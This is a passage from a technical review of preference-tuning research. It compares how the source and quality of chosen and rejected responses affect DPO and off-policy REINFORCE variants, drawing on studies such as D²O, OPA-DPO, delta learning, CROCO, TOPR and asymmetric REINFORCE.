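Choosing the model's own unfiltered samples can't raise their probability on average, but it can hold the model in place. At the first update, the upward push on these samples averages zero, for the same reason that the downward push on refreshed rejected samples does. Once the policy has moved, stored samples from the reference model pull every response back toward its original probability, which is the opposite of what stored samples do on the rejected side.

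Duan and colleagues based a method called D²O on this idea. They wanted to make harmful responses less likely without damaging the model, and they distrusted the dataset's chosen responses, many of which were toxic. Their loss compares one harmful response with the average log-ratio of 11 samples from the model. The experiment used Alpaca-7B and about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored harmfulness, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

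| Training | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | −1.02 |
| DPO, model's samples over harmful responses | −2.97 |
| D²O | −4.27 |
| D²O, samples written without extra instructions | 1.09 |
| Harmful responses pushed down, nothing chosen | −0.91 |

The fifth row matters most. In the main runs, the sampling prompts included instructions to behave morally, so the chosen responses were better than the model's usual answers. Without those instructions, about 95% of the improvement disappeared. Duan and colleagues attribute the loss to less varied and more harmful samples. The loss was so large because Alpaca's plain samples were often harmful, and choosing them kept the model near its old behavior. Training with no chosen responses reduced harmfulness more than choosing these samples did, but it also made the answers less helpful. Most of the benefit therefore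 came from the moral instructions, which meant that the chosen responses were no longer the model's plain samples.

Wang and colleagues started from self-rewarding training, in which a model scores several of its own responses and is trained with DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the score gap between the two shrank to a ninth of its original size, which left the model less to learn from. They therefore sampled seven responses from the initial model as well as seven from the current one. The current model's best response was still the chosen one, but the initial model's worst became the rejected one whenever it scored below the current model's worst.

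| Round | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, both from current model | Rejected side may come from initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% |

In the first round the current and initial models are the same, so the 1-point lead can only reflect chance or the larger pool from which to pick a bad response. The lead grew after the models diverged, as one would expect if old samples let DPO extend the progress already made. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a pool of 14 current samples in the later rounds, so the larger pool may account for some of the lead.

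### SFT on the chosen responses first

The other way to get on-policy chosen responses is to take better responses from elsewhere and run SFT on them before DPO, so that the model would plausibly write them. The rejected responses often come from the model as it was before SFT, so the pairs resemble the ones in this section, with the new model's kind of answer preferred to the old model's. DPO then moves the model further in the same direction as SFT. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this lowers the probability of all the training data in favor of "extrapolated responses".

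Yang and colleagues tested this approach, which they call on-policy alignment (OPA), in a method named OPA-DPO. They define a response as on-policy if the reference model assigns it a probability above some small threshold, whoever wrote it. LLaVA-1.5 described 4,800 images, then GPT-4V marked the hallucinations sentence by sentence and corrected them with as few changes as possible. The researchers ran two epochs of SFT on these corrections and on reference answers from an existing dataset, then four epochs of DPO with the model's original descriptions as the rejected responses.

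The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations on AMBER and on Object HalBench, a similar test.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

SFT helps on its own, so the last two rows don't isolate the benefit of making the chosen responses on-policy. A fairer test is whether the two stages do more together than their separate effects would predict. On AMBER, SFT alone leaves the 7B model with 67% of its original hallucination rate, and DPO alone leaves it with 65%. If these effects multiplied, the combined rate would be 15.1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The combination also beat this prediction for the 13B model on both benchmarks, but not for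 the 7B model on Object HalBench. SFT seems to make DPO modestly more effective here.

The improvement came with lower coverage of real objects. The share of them that the 7B model mentioned on AMBER rose from 51.6% to 52.8% after SFT, then fell to 47.9% after DPO. It was 48.0% with DPO alone, so the drop came from the DPO stage. The DPO loss also had two extra parts. One compares the same answer paired with an intact image and with a partly masked one, and the other keeps the chosen responses from losing probability. Without the image part, the 7B model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of AMBER responses, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

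Yang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why DPO can't learn off-policy responses directly. The first is that the policy can "never" learn a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability, because the KL penalty would be infinite. But language models don't assign exact zeros. Raising a response's probability from $10^{-40}$ to 1% adds only about 0.9 to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.09 units of reward when beta is 0.1. The policy can therefore learn such a response, though the response needs a large reward advantage to become common.

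Their second, better reason is that the weight $w$ shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and it can become very small long before the model is likely to generate the chosen response. The weight drops below 1% at a gap of 46. If a chosen response started at a log probability of −208 and its increase accounted for the whole gap, it would still be at −162. In the experiment, DPO without SFT barely changed the probability of GPT-4V's corrections.

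They also measured how far each stage moved the 7B model. The average KL divergence per token was 0.276 between the original model and the SFT model, but only 0.025 between the SFT model and the final one, and 0.039 when DPO started from the original. They take this as a sign that the KL constraint restricts DPO. But the SFT stage also used a learning rate 20 times DPO's, which would produce much the same pattern.

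Yu and colleagues ran a related ablation in April 2026 with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct. The pairs came from MMPR, which other researchers had collected for a different model family, InternVL. Ordinary DPO converged slowly. With an SFT term added to the loss, training progressed quickly at first, slowed, then sped up again, which they interpreted as the model first adapting to the dataset's format. SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO was the most stable and had the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy (the share of pairs that the implicit rewards rank correctly).

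They report no benchmark scores for these three runs, and a low loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The ordinary DPO run also used a beta of only 0.001. At that setting, a log-ratio gap of 100 lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.64, so the low beta may be as much a cause of the slow convergence as the mismatch between model and data.

Their main experiment shows that an on-policy chosen response isn't enough by itself to improve the model. Qwen3-VL wrote 32 responses to each question about diagrams, charts and scientific images, and both sides of every pair came from these. Training on pairs chosen by whether the final answer was correct lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. Training on pairs chosen with a rubric, a list of specific points that a response to that question should get right, raised it from 81.1 to 82.7.

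### Editing the model's own answer

Editing seems to offer a compromise, since most of the chosen response is still the model's own. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, one edit kept the outline and corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three. The edited and original answers shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer and 39% for two samples from Llama. Meta used human edits in developing Llama 3.1, though apparently to widen the quality gap rather than to keep the changes small.

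Llama assigned low probabilities to both the edits and GPT-4-turbo's new answers, so the edits were not on-policy by that measure. The two kinds of pair also produced similar training curves, but their effects on benchmark scores were very different. This suggests that editing helped by removing irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses, not by making the chosen text likely.

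DPO also made poor use of the edits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared it with a loss called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero's loss treats the two responses separately, so lowering the rejected response's probability can't make up for a drop in the chosen response's probability. On the edited pairs, APO-zero raised the average scores on the two versions of MixEval-Hard by 2.9 and 4.4 points, while DPO changed them by −1.7 and +2.8. On pairs with GPT-4-turbo's new answers, APO-zero still lowered both scores, by 2.7 and 12.0 points, and the second drop was larger than DPO's. Protecting the chosen response was therefore not enough without also removing the irrelevant differences between the two responses.

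## Which combination of sources works best, and is quality the real cause?

Most experiments on the source of preference data cover only one or two of the four combinations. Yan and colleagues tested all four, first in a toy model and then in two language models. On-policy responses on both sides worked best each time. But the order of the other three differed between the two language models, and the responses varied in quality as well as source.

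### Four starting points in a toy model

The toy model is the small network described earlier, which spreads its probability over ten possible responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four serve as rejected, and the other two never appear in training. Yan and colleagues simulated on-policy responses by giving them a starting probability of 0.12, and off-policy responses by giving them one of 0.02.

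When both the chosen and rejected responses were on-policy, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the two responses outside the data. Yan and colleagues explain that a rejected response's probability takes longer to become negligible if it starts out higher. According to their gradient argument, this delays the point at which the model stops learning from the chosen response.

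The four starting points are not equally difficult, however, because the ten probabilities have to sum to one.

| Chosen / rejected | Each chosen response | Each rejected response | Each response outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

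In the list model, when both sides are off-policy, each response outside the pair starts 21 times as likely as the response the model is supposed to learn. When both sides are on-policy, the responses outside the pair start with almost no probability. A DPO step multiplies the probability of every outside response by the same factor, so those that start with more probability can gain more. The starting point therefore explains part of the advantage of on-policy pairs. In a real language model, however, almost all the probability lies outside any single pair of long responses, whatever their source.

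### The same comparison on mathematics problems

Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst using the reference solution. They dropped problems whose solutions were all good or all bad, which left 5,826 pairs. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

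GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 MATH problems and 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not in the training data. The figures below are the percentages of answers that got full marks, which required both a correct result and a correct method.

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, both tests | 33B, both tests | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
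| Starting model | 32.2 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

With the 13B model, on-policy responses helped on either side, but more on the rejected side. But with the 33B model, fully off-policy pairs came second, ahead of both mixed combinations. All four combinations improved the 33B model on MATH, and their scores were within 1.7 points of each other, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed combinations were clearly behind only on SuperCLUE, where they lost about 5 and 7 points.

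The combined scores for the 13B model also seem to contain a mistake. SuperCLUE makes up 35% of the test questions but has 65% of the weight in the 13B averages, as if someone had swapped the sizes of the two tests. With the right weights, the four combinations keep their order, but the model trained to prefer off-policy over on-policy responses drops from just above the starting model to just below it.

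A bigger problem is that the 13B model never trained on its own samples. It produced too few good solutions, so Yan and colleagues used the 33B model's samples instead. They argue that the two models write almost the same text because they share their training data. The 33B model gave its own samples an average probability of about 0.70 per token, while the 13B model gave them about 0.40. The 13B model's average was only 0.19 for the dataset's solutions and 0.18 for Qwen's. So the 13B model's gain of 4.9 points on the two tests combined came from "on-policy" responses that were fairly likely under the 13B model but were written by a stronger, related one.

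Quality also changed with the source. GPT-4 had compared the two on-policy responses in each pair, but apparently nobody checked that Qwen's answers were wrong before using them as rejected responses. Changing the rejected source therefore also removed GPT-4's comparison, and DPO may have lowered the probability of some correct solutions. On the chosen side, the change replaced a model's best of eight attempts with a reference solution in a different style.

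Yan and colleagues attribute the ranking to how fast the rejected responses lose probability. That fall was slowest when both sides were on-policy, at 0.004 per token in log probability for the 33B model, compared with 0.07 to 0.31 for the other combinations. But this doesn't explain the rest of the ranking, because among the other three combinations in the 13B model, a faster fall went with a better score. In both models, the best combination was also the only one in which the chosen responses lost probability, so this displacement did no visible harm here.

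The experiment supports training on judged samples from the model or a closely related one over the three alternatives tested. It doesn't show whether the chosen or the rejected side benefits more from on-policy text.

### What fresh samples and negative gradients contribute

An earlier study by Tajwar and colleagues is often cited as evidence for on-policy data, but Tajwar and colleagues compared training methods rather than sources for each side of a pair. They classified each method by whether it generates new responses during training and whether it lowers the probability of any response.

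| Data | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO, IPO |
| New samples from the policy | SFT on the best new samples | PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm |

They compared these methods on small problems with a known reward, on synthetic language tasks, and on full-scale tasks based on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. New samples and negative gradients each generally improved on SFT with a fixed dataset, and the two benefits were complementary. The benefit of new samples is surprising because they added no new human judgments. They were scored by a reward model trained on the original preference data.

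Sampling new responses from the policy during training helped most when the reference model rarely wrote high-reward responses, because the policy could move toward them gradually and generate new samples along the way. Negative gradients helped most when the preference data were also very different from what the reference model usually wrote. If the reference model already gave the best responses high probability, SFT on a fixed dataset could be enough.

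Tajwar and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of objective. SFT has a mode-covering objective, which favors raising the probability of all the good responses in the data at once. Reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods are mode-seeking, so they can quickly concentrate probability on a few good responses. The two objectives correspond to KL divergences with the arguments in opposite order, so the mode-covering one averages over the target distribution and the mode-seeking one averages over the policy.

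The word "suboptimal" in the paper's title matters because a mediocre sample from the policy can still be useful if it is ranked against other samples, since the negative gradient can lower its probability. But the paper's comparison of methods doesn't hold response quality fixed. As the policy improves, its new samples improve too, so a method that keeps sampling trains on better text as well as more on-policy text.

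### Varying quality without on-policy text

Pan and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the pairs off-policy and varying their quality. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from UltraFeedback itself, a later version of the dataset, and models in the Mistral series, and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, varying the quality of one side of the pair at a time.

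The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%. The rejected response is always the worst of the five in the third column, and the chosen response is always the best of the five in the fourth.

| Quality of the varied response | Average reward score | Win rate, chosen side varied | Win rate, rejected side varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.93 | 36.5 | – |
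| High | −3.22 | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | −4.18 | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | −4.90 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | −8.54 | – | 36.5 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points to the win rate, or 2.7 per point of reward. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9 points, or about 0.5 per point of reward. Per point of reward, the chosen response's quality therefore had roughly five times the effect. The win rate still rose at every step as the rejected response got worse, whereas Pan and colleagues describe the effect of rejected quality as non-monotonic.

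The imbalance is mostly confined to AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, changing the quality of either side moved the score by at most 1.8 points. On IFEval, the score varied by 1.6 points with chosen quality and 1.4 with rejected quality. Chosen quality had a somewhat larger effect than rejected quality on MMLU (3.4 points versus 2.3) and TruthfulQA (6.1 versus 3.6).

Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues controlled that gap in a second experiment. The results for their six datasets are below, sorted by the quality of the chosen responses.

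| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap to rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The first and second rows use the same chosen responses, as do the third and fourth. Within each of these pairs of rows, a wider gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. The first and fifth rows have almost the same gap, so the gap alone can't explain the 8.7-point difference in their win rates. The chosen responses in those two rows differ in quality by about two points of reward, and so do the rejected responses.

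These experiments keep the trained model's own text out of the pairs, but they don't remove every effect of source. One model may have written a large share of the best responses and another a large share of the worst, which would give each quality level its own style. "Quality" also means whatever the reward model scores highly, and AlpacaEval's judge may score some of the same features highly. Pan and colleagues defend the reward model with a test on 10,000 prompts where its rankings differed from those of a language model acting as judge. DPO worked better with the reward model's rankings.

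### Learning from two weak responses

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, from July 2025, argues that a model can improve even if both responses in each pair are weaker than its own, because what matters is the difference in quality between them, the "delta". Under this hypothesis, SFT on such chosen responses should harm the model or at best do nothing, while preference training on the pairs should raise it above the quality of the responses it trains on.

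An initial test removed from UltraFeedback the responses of any model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

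The main experiment rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3. For the original data, many models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, responded to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts and the starting model but, instead of using a judge, took all the chosen responses from one small model and all the rejected ones from the next smaller model in the same family.

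| Chosen / rejected source | Chosen source's own average | Average after DPO | Chosen source's own GSM8K | GSM8K after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B / Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

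The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although its chosen responses averaged 3.98 out of 5 in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 4.44 for the original's. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

The chosen sources were stronger than the starting model at some skills. Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly higher on average and twice as high on MATH, at 63.1 against 31.2. Even Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 41.6 on MATH, so the starting model's rise to 39.9 after training on the 1.5B model's responses may be ordinary learning from a better source. The stronger evidence comes from skills at which the chosen source was clearly worse. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 10 points below the starting model on GSM8K and 27 points below it on IFEval, yet its responses helped raise the starting model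 by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on IFEval.

### How large a difference, and how good a chosen response?

To find out when the recipe works, the researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 on the 5-point scale, then leveled off. Better chosen responses helped mostly until they reached the starting model's level, and little after that. DPO with the 3B model's responses on the chosen side beat SFT on the 72B model's responses, though the starting model had already been through SFT on strong responses and may have had little to gain from more.

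Preference training harmed the model being trained when the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model. In both pairings, the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. The researchers suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering their probability teaches the model to avoid good behavior.

Using the size rule instead of a judge made little difference in this setting. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the best-performing pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule.

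Developers have since used the size rule in released models, including SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. Those releases use a large difference between the two sources, but they don't test whether weak chosen responses are enough, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote their chosen responses, is far larger than the models that wrote the chosen responses in the main experiment. Curci and colleagues also found that the rule failed in other settings, using fixed pairs of models.

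### A proof for a simple classifier

The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of random numbers, and its correct label is positive if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$, where $\theta^*$ is a hidden vector. The student and its two teachers are vectors too, and the accuracy of each depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. For example, a model at an angle of 36° is wrong on 36/180 of inputs, so its accuracy is 80%.

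The student learns to prefer the labels of the better teacher $\theta_c$ to those of the worse teacher $\theta_r$. Its average update points in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the teachers' angles to $\theta^*$, and $\theta^*$ has length 1, then

$$v \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

The update therefore always contains a push toward the right answer, no matter how bad the teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse. But in a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student.

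But the improvement can be very small. If the errors of the student and both teachers are mutually perpendicular, stopping at the best point in this example raises the student's accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.2%, and training for too long lowers it toward 57%. If the teachers' errors instead point in the same direction, most of them cancel in $v$, and stopping at the best point gives 87.4%.

This suggests a reason to take both responses from one model family. Models in a family probably share many traits, so the differences between their responses may come more from ability and less from irrelevant style. This remains a conjecture for language models.

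### Swapping in another model's responses

The main delta learning experiment used only off-policy pairs, so its success doesn't show whether on-policy pairs would have worked better. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared the two by running the same recipe on a model's own responses and on another model's.

The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages, and EuroLLM-9B answered every prompt 64 times in each language. A reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt became the rejected response. They then trained EuroLLM-9B again on answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

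The table shows the change on EuroEval, a collection of benchmarks in European languages, averaged over the seven languages.

| Training of EuroLLM-9B | Own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring answers, each language separately | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT on the highest-scoring answers, all languages together | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO, each language separately | +0.7 | +0.1 |
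| DPO, all languages together | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data and that the source of the responses, not their quality, explains the gap. But the differences under DPO are small and depend heavily on Italian, which has only three benchmarks. Without Italian, separate training gains 0.18 points from either source, while joint training still gains more from the model's own answers (0.72 points) than from off-policy ones (0.25).

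Quality wasn't constant either, since the reward model gave aya-3B's answers lower scores on average. The researchers also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so aya-3B's 64 answers to a prompt were probably more alike, with less contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. An advantage for the model's own answers could therefore come from their source, the quality of the chosen answers, or the difference within each pair.

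The opposite swap, training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's higher-scoring answers, would have been more informative. If those answers had helped aya-3B less than its own did, quality would be an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained aya-3B on its own answers but didn't report this swap.

The SFT results partly fit the delta learning hypothesis. SFT on a weaker model's best answers did considerable harm, whereas DPO on pairs from the same weaker model did almost none. However, DPO produced hardly any of the improvement the hypothesis predicts.

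Generating new answers during training didn't help in this study. In a test on Danish, offline DPO on the model's stored answers raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The online version had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from.

### Does chosen quality set a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, even though both used DPO on off-policy pairs and started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since both found that widening the quality gap eventually stops helping much. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that point, varying the chosen response would have had the larger effect.

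They differ on whether better chosen responses keep helping once those responses are as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues didn't report reward scores for the starting model's responses, so it's unclear which of their quality levels were better than the model's own. If the low and medium levels were worse, much of the improvement from better chosen responses would be consistent with the delta learning results.

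Their experiment on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with lower-scoring responses, gives some support to this reading. Training on pairs of low and worst responses lowered the starting model's average over five benchmarks from 54.5 to 53.5, mainly because its IFEval score fell by almost 8 points. But the two responses in these pairs differed by only about 1 point of reward on average, so the weak contrast could also explain the drop.

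The choice of benchmark explains more of the conflict. AlpacaEval provides most of the evidence for Pan and colleagues' argument but makes up only one-eleventh of the delta learning average. In the delta learning experiments, too, AlpacaEval scores varied much more than the average. The three small-model datasets produced averages between 59.3 and 63.4, but AlpacaEval scores of 15.8, 24.9 and 36.1.

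Those scores also show that a trained model can outscore the model that wrote its chosen responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 17.8 on AlpacaEval, yet training with its responses as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected raised the starting model's score from 12.2 to 36.1. That is almost the same as Pan and colleagues' result with their best chosen responses, and the formula for fixed sources predicts this kind of overshoot when beta is small.

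The two sets of results are compatible if DPO needs chosen responses that are roughly as good as the model's own and that differ from the rejected ones in a clear, relevant way. Chosen responses better than that may still improve open-ended answers but add little on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Quality therefore explains much of what might look like an effect of source. Changing only the quality of off-policy pairs moved AlpacaEval by more than 10 points, and entirely off-policy pairs raised an eleven-benchmark average by 6 points. But none of these experiments rules out an additional benefit from on-policy text. A clean test would use the same judge for both sources and match the pairs on chosen quality, the gap between the responses, and how reliably style predicts the label. Pan and colleagues came closest by replacing a small share of their off-policy responses with the model's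 own at two levels of chosen quality.

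## Does the asymmetry appear when responses are scored singly?

Training on a preference pair pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down at the same time, which makes it hard to tell where off-policy text does more harm. Reinforcement learning gives each response its own reward, so researchers can treat good and bad responses differently. The asymmetry does appear there, since a model can safely keep training on old good responses, but old bad ones can ruin it unless something limits how strongly training pushes their probability down. Most of this evidence comes from the model's own earlier samples, not from text by humans or other models.

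### REINFORCE, baselines and importance weights

REINFORCE samples a response $y$ from the policy, gets a reward $R(y)$, and moves the parameters along $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This update makes the response more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A baseline $V$ is a number subtracted from the reward, often the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. When the samples come from the current policy, the baseline only reduces noise, because the gradient of the log probability averages to zero over those samples. If the samples come from another distribution $\mu$, that average is no longer zero, and the baseline changes what the model learns.

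Importance weighting corrects for sampling responses from $\mu$ instead of the current policy $\pi_\theta$ by multiplying each update by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. The correction is right on average but very noisy, because the ratio is a product over tokens. For a 300-token response, the weight is about 380 if $\pi_\theta$ gives each token 2% more probability than $\mu$ did, and about 0.002 if it gives each token 2% less.

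### Why old bad responses are dangerous

A positive reward raises a stored response's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the response's probability in the list model, so the increase shrinks as the response becomes more probable.

A negative reward lowers the logit in proportion to the same $1-p$, so the push doesn't fade as $p$ falls, and the log probability has no lower limit. With fresh sampling, the average push does fade, because the policy rarely generates unlikely responses. As $p$ falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the average push from fresh samples drops from 0.16 to 0.001, while the push from a stored copy rises from 0.80 to 0.999. Pushing down such unlikely text also causes the squeezing effect.

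### TOPR

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, built this brake into the update. Their method, TOPR, moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\,\omega(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad \omega(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(y) \ge 0 \\ \min\!\big(1,\ \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)\big) & \text{if } R(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

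When a bad response becomes a tenth as likely as it was when the model wrote it, its weight in training also falls to a tenth. Good responses keep their full weight however unlikely they are. Ordinary importance weighting would give almost no weight to an unlikely good response, even though the model can learn a lot from it.

For the main test, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Correct solutions received a score of +1 and incorrect ones −1. The model then trained on these samples for one epoch, with no baseline or KL penalty.

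- Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were degenerate.
- PPO made little progress, since it stops learning from most responses once their probability has changed by more than 20%.
- DPO, trained on pairs of these solutions, coped well with the old data but finished well below TOPR.
- TOPR had the highest accuracy of the four.

Training on only the correct solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR did. The incorrect solutions were therefore worth keeping, provided that the pressure to make them less likely could fade.

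The cap of 1 on the weight mattered less. Uncapped importance weighting did equally well in the standard setup but failed in a harsher test with 60% incorrect solutions and a much looser limit on gradient size. In that test, training with uncapped weights raised the share of the model's solutions that contained bad reasoning from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

### Lowering the baseline instead

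*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) uses no importance weights and changes only the baseline. If rewards are 0 or 1, a baseline of 0 amounts to SFT on the successes, and a baseline of 1 trains only on the failures.

In the list model, the average change in a response's logit is

$$\Delta z_y = s\,\big[\,\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - (V^{\mu} - V)\,\pi(y)\,\big]$$

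where $V^\mu$ is the average reward of the samples. If the baseline is below $V^\mu$, the last term holds a response back more strongly as it becomes more likely. Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy then settles on a distribution whose average reward is at least as high as that of $\mu$. If the baseline equals $V^\mu$, the term vanishes and the logits keep drifting apart. All the probability usually ends up on the one response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, which need not be the best one. Above $V^\mu$, the result depends on the starting policy and can be worse than $\mu$.

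Suppose the names Luna, Milo and Pip now have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the samples come from the original model. The samples' average reward is 0.34.

| Baseline | Luna | Milo | Pip | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| −0.34 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

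With a baseline of 0.34, the best name has disappeared, so another round of sampling can't bring it back. A very low baseline preserves every name, but learning is slow. In a test with 100 options, Arnal and colleagues saw the same sudden loss of variety when the baseline crossed the average reward, and 40 rounds of resampling and training did not restore the variety.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems, refreshing the sampling model only every 250 updates. The baseline was the average reward of eight responses plus a fixed shift. Training accuracy rose as the shift approached zero from below, then collapsed at zero and above. All seven Llama runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while a shift of −0.1, which is small relative to the rewards of +1 and −1, kept training stable.

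With this shift, both models learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that uses the group's average reward as its baseline. The advantage was less clear in an outside comparison using stale samples. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4, but GRPO scored higher on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

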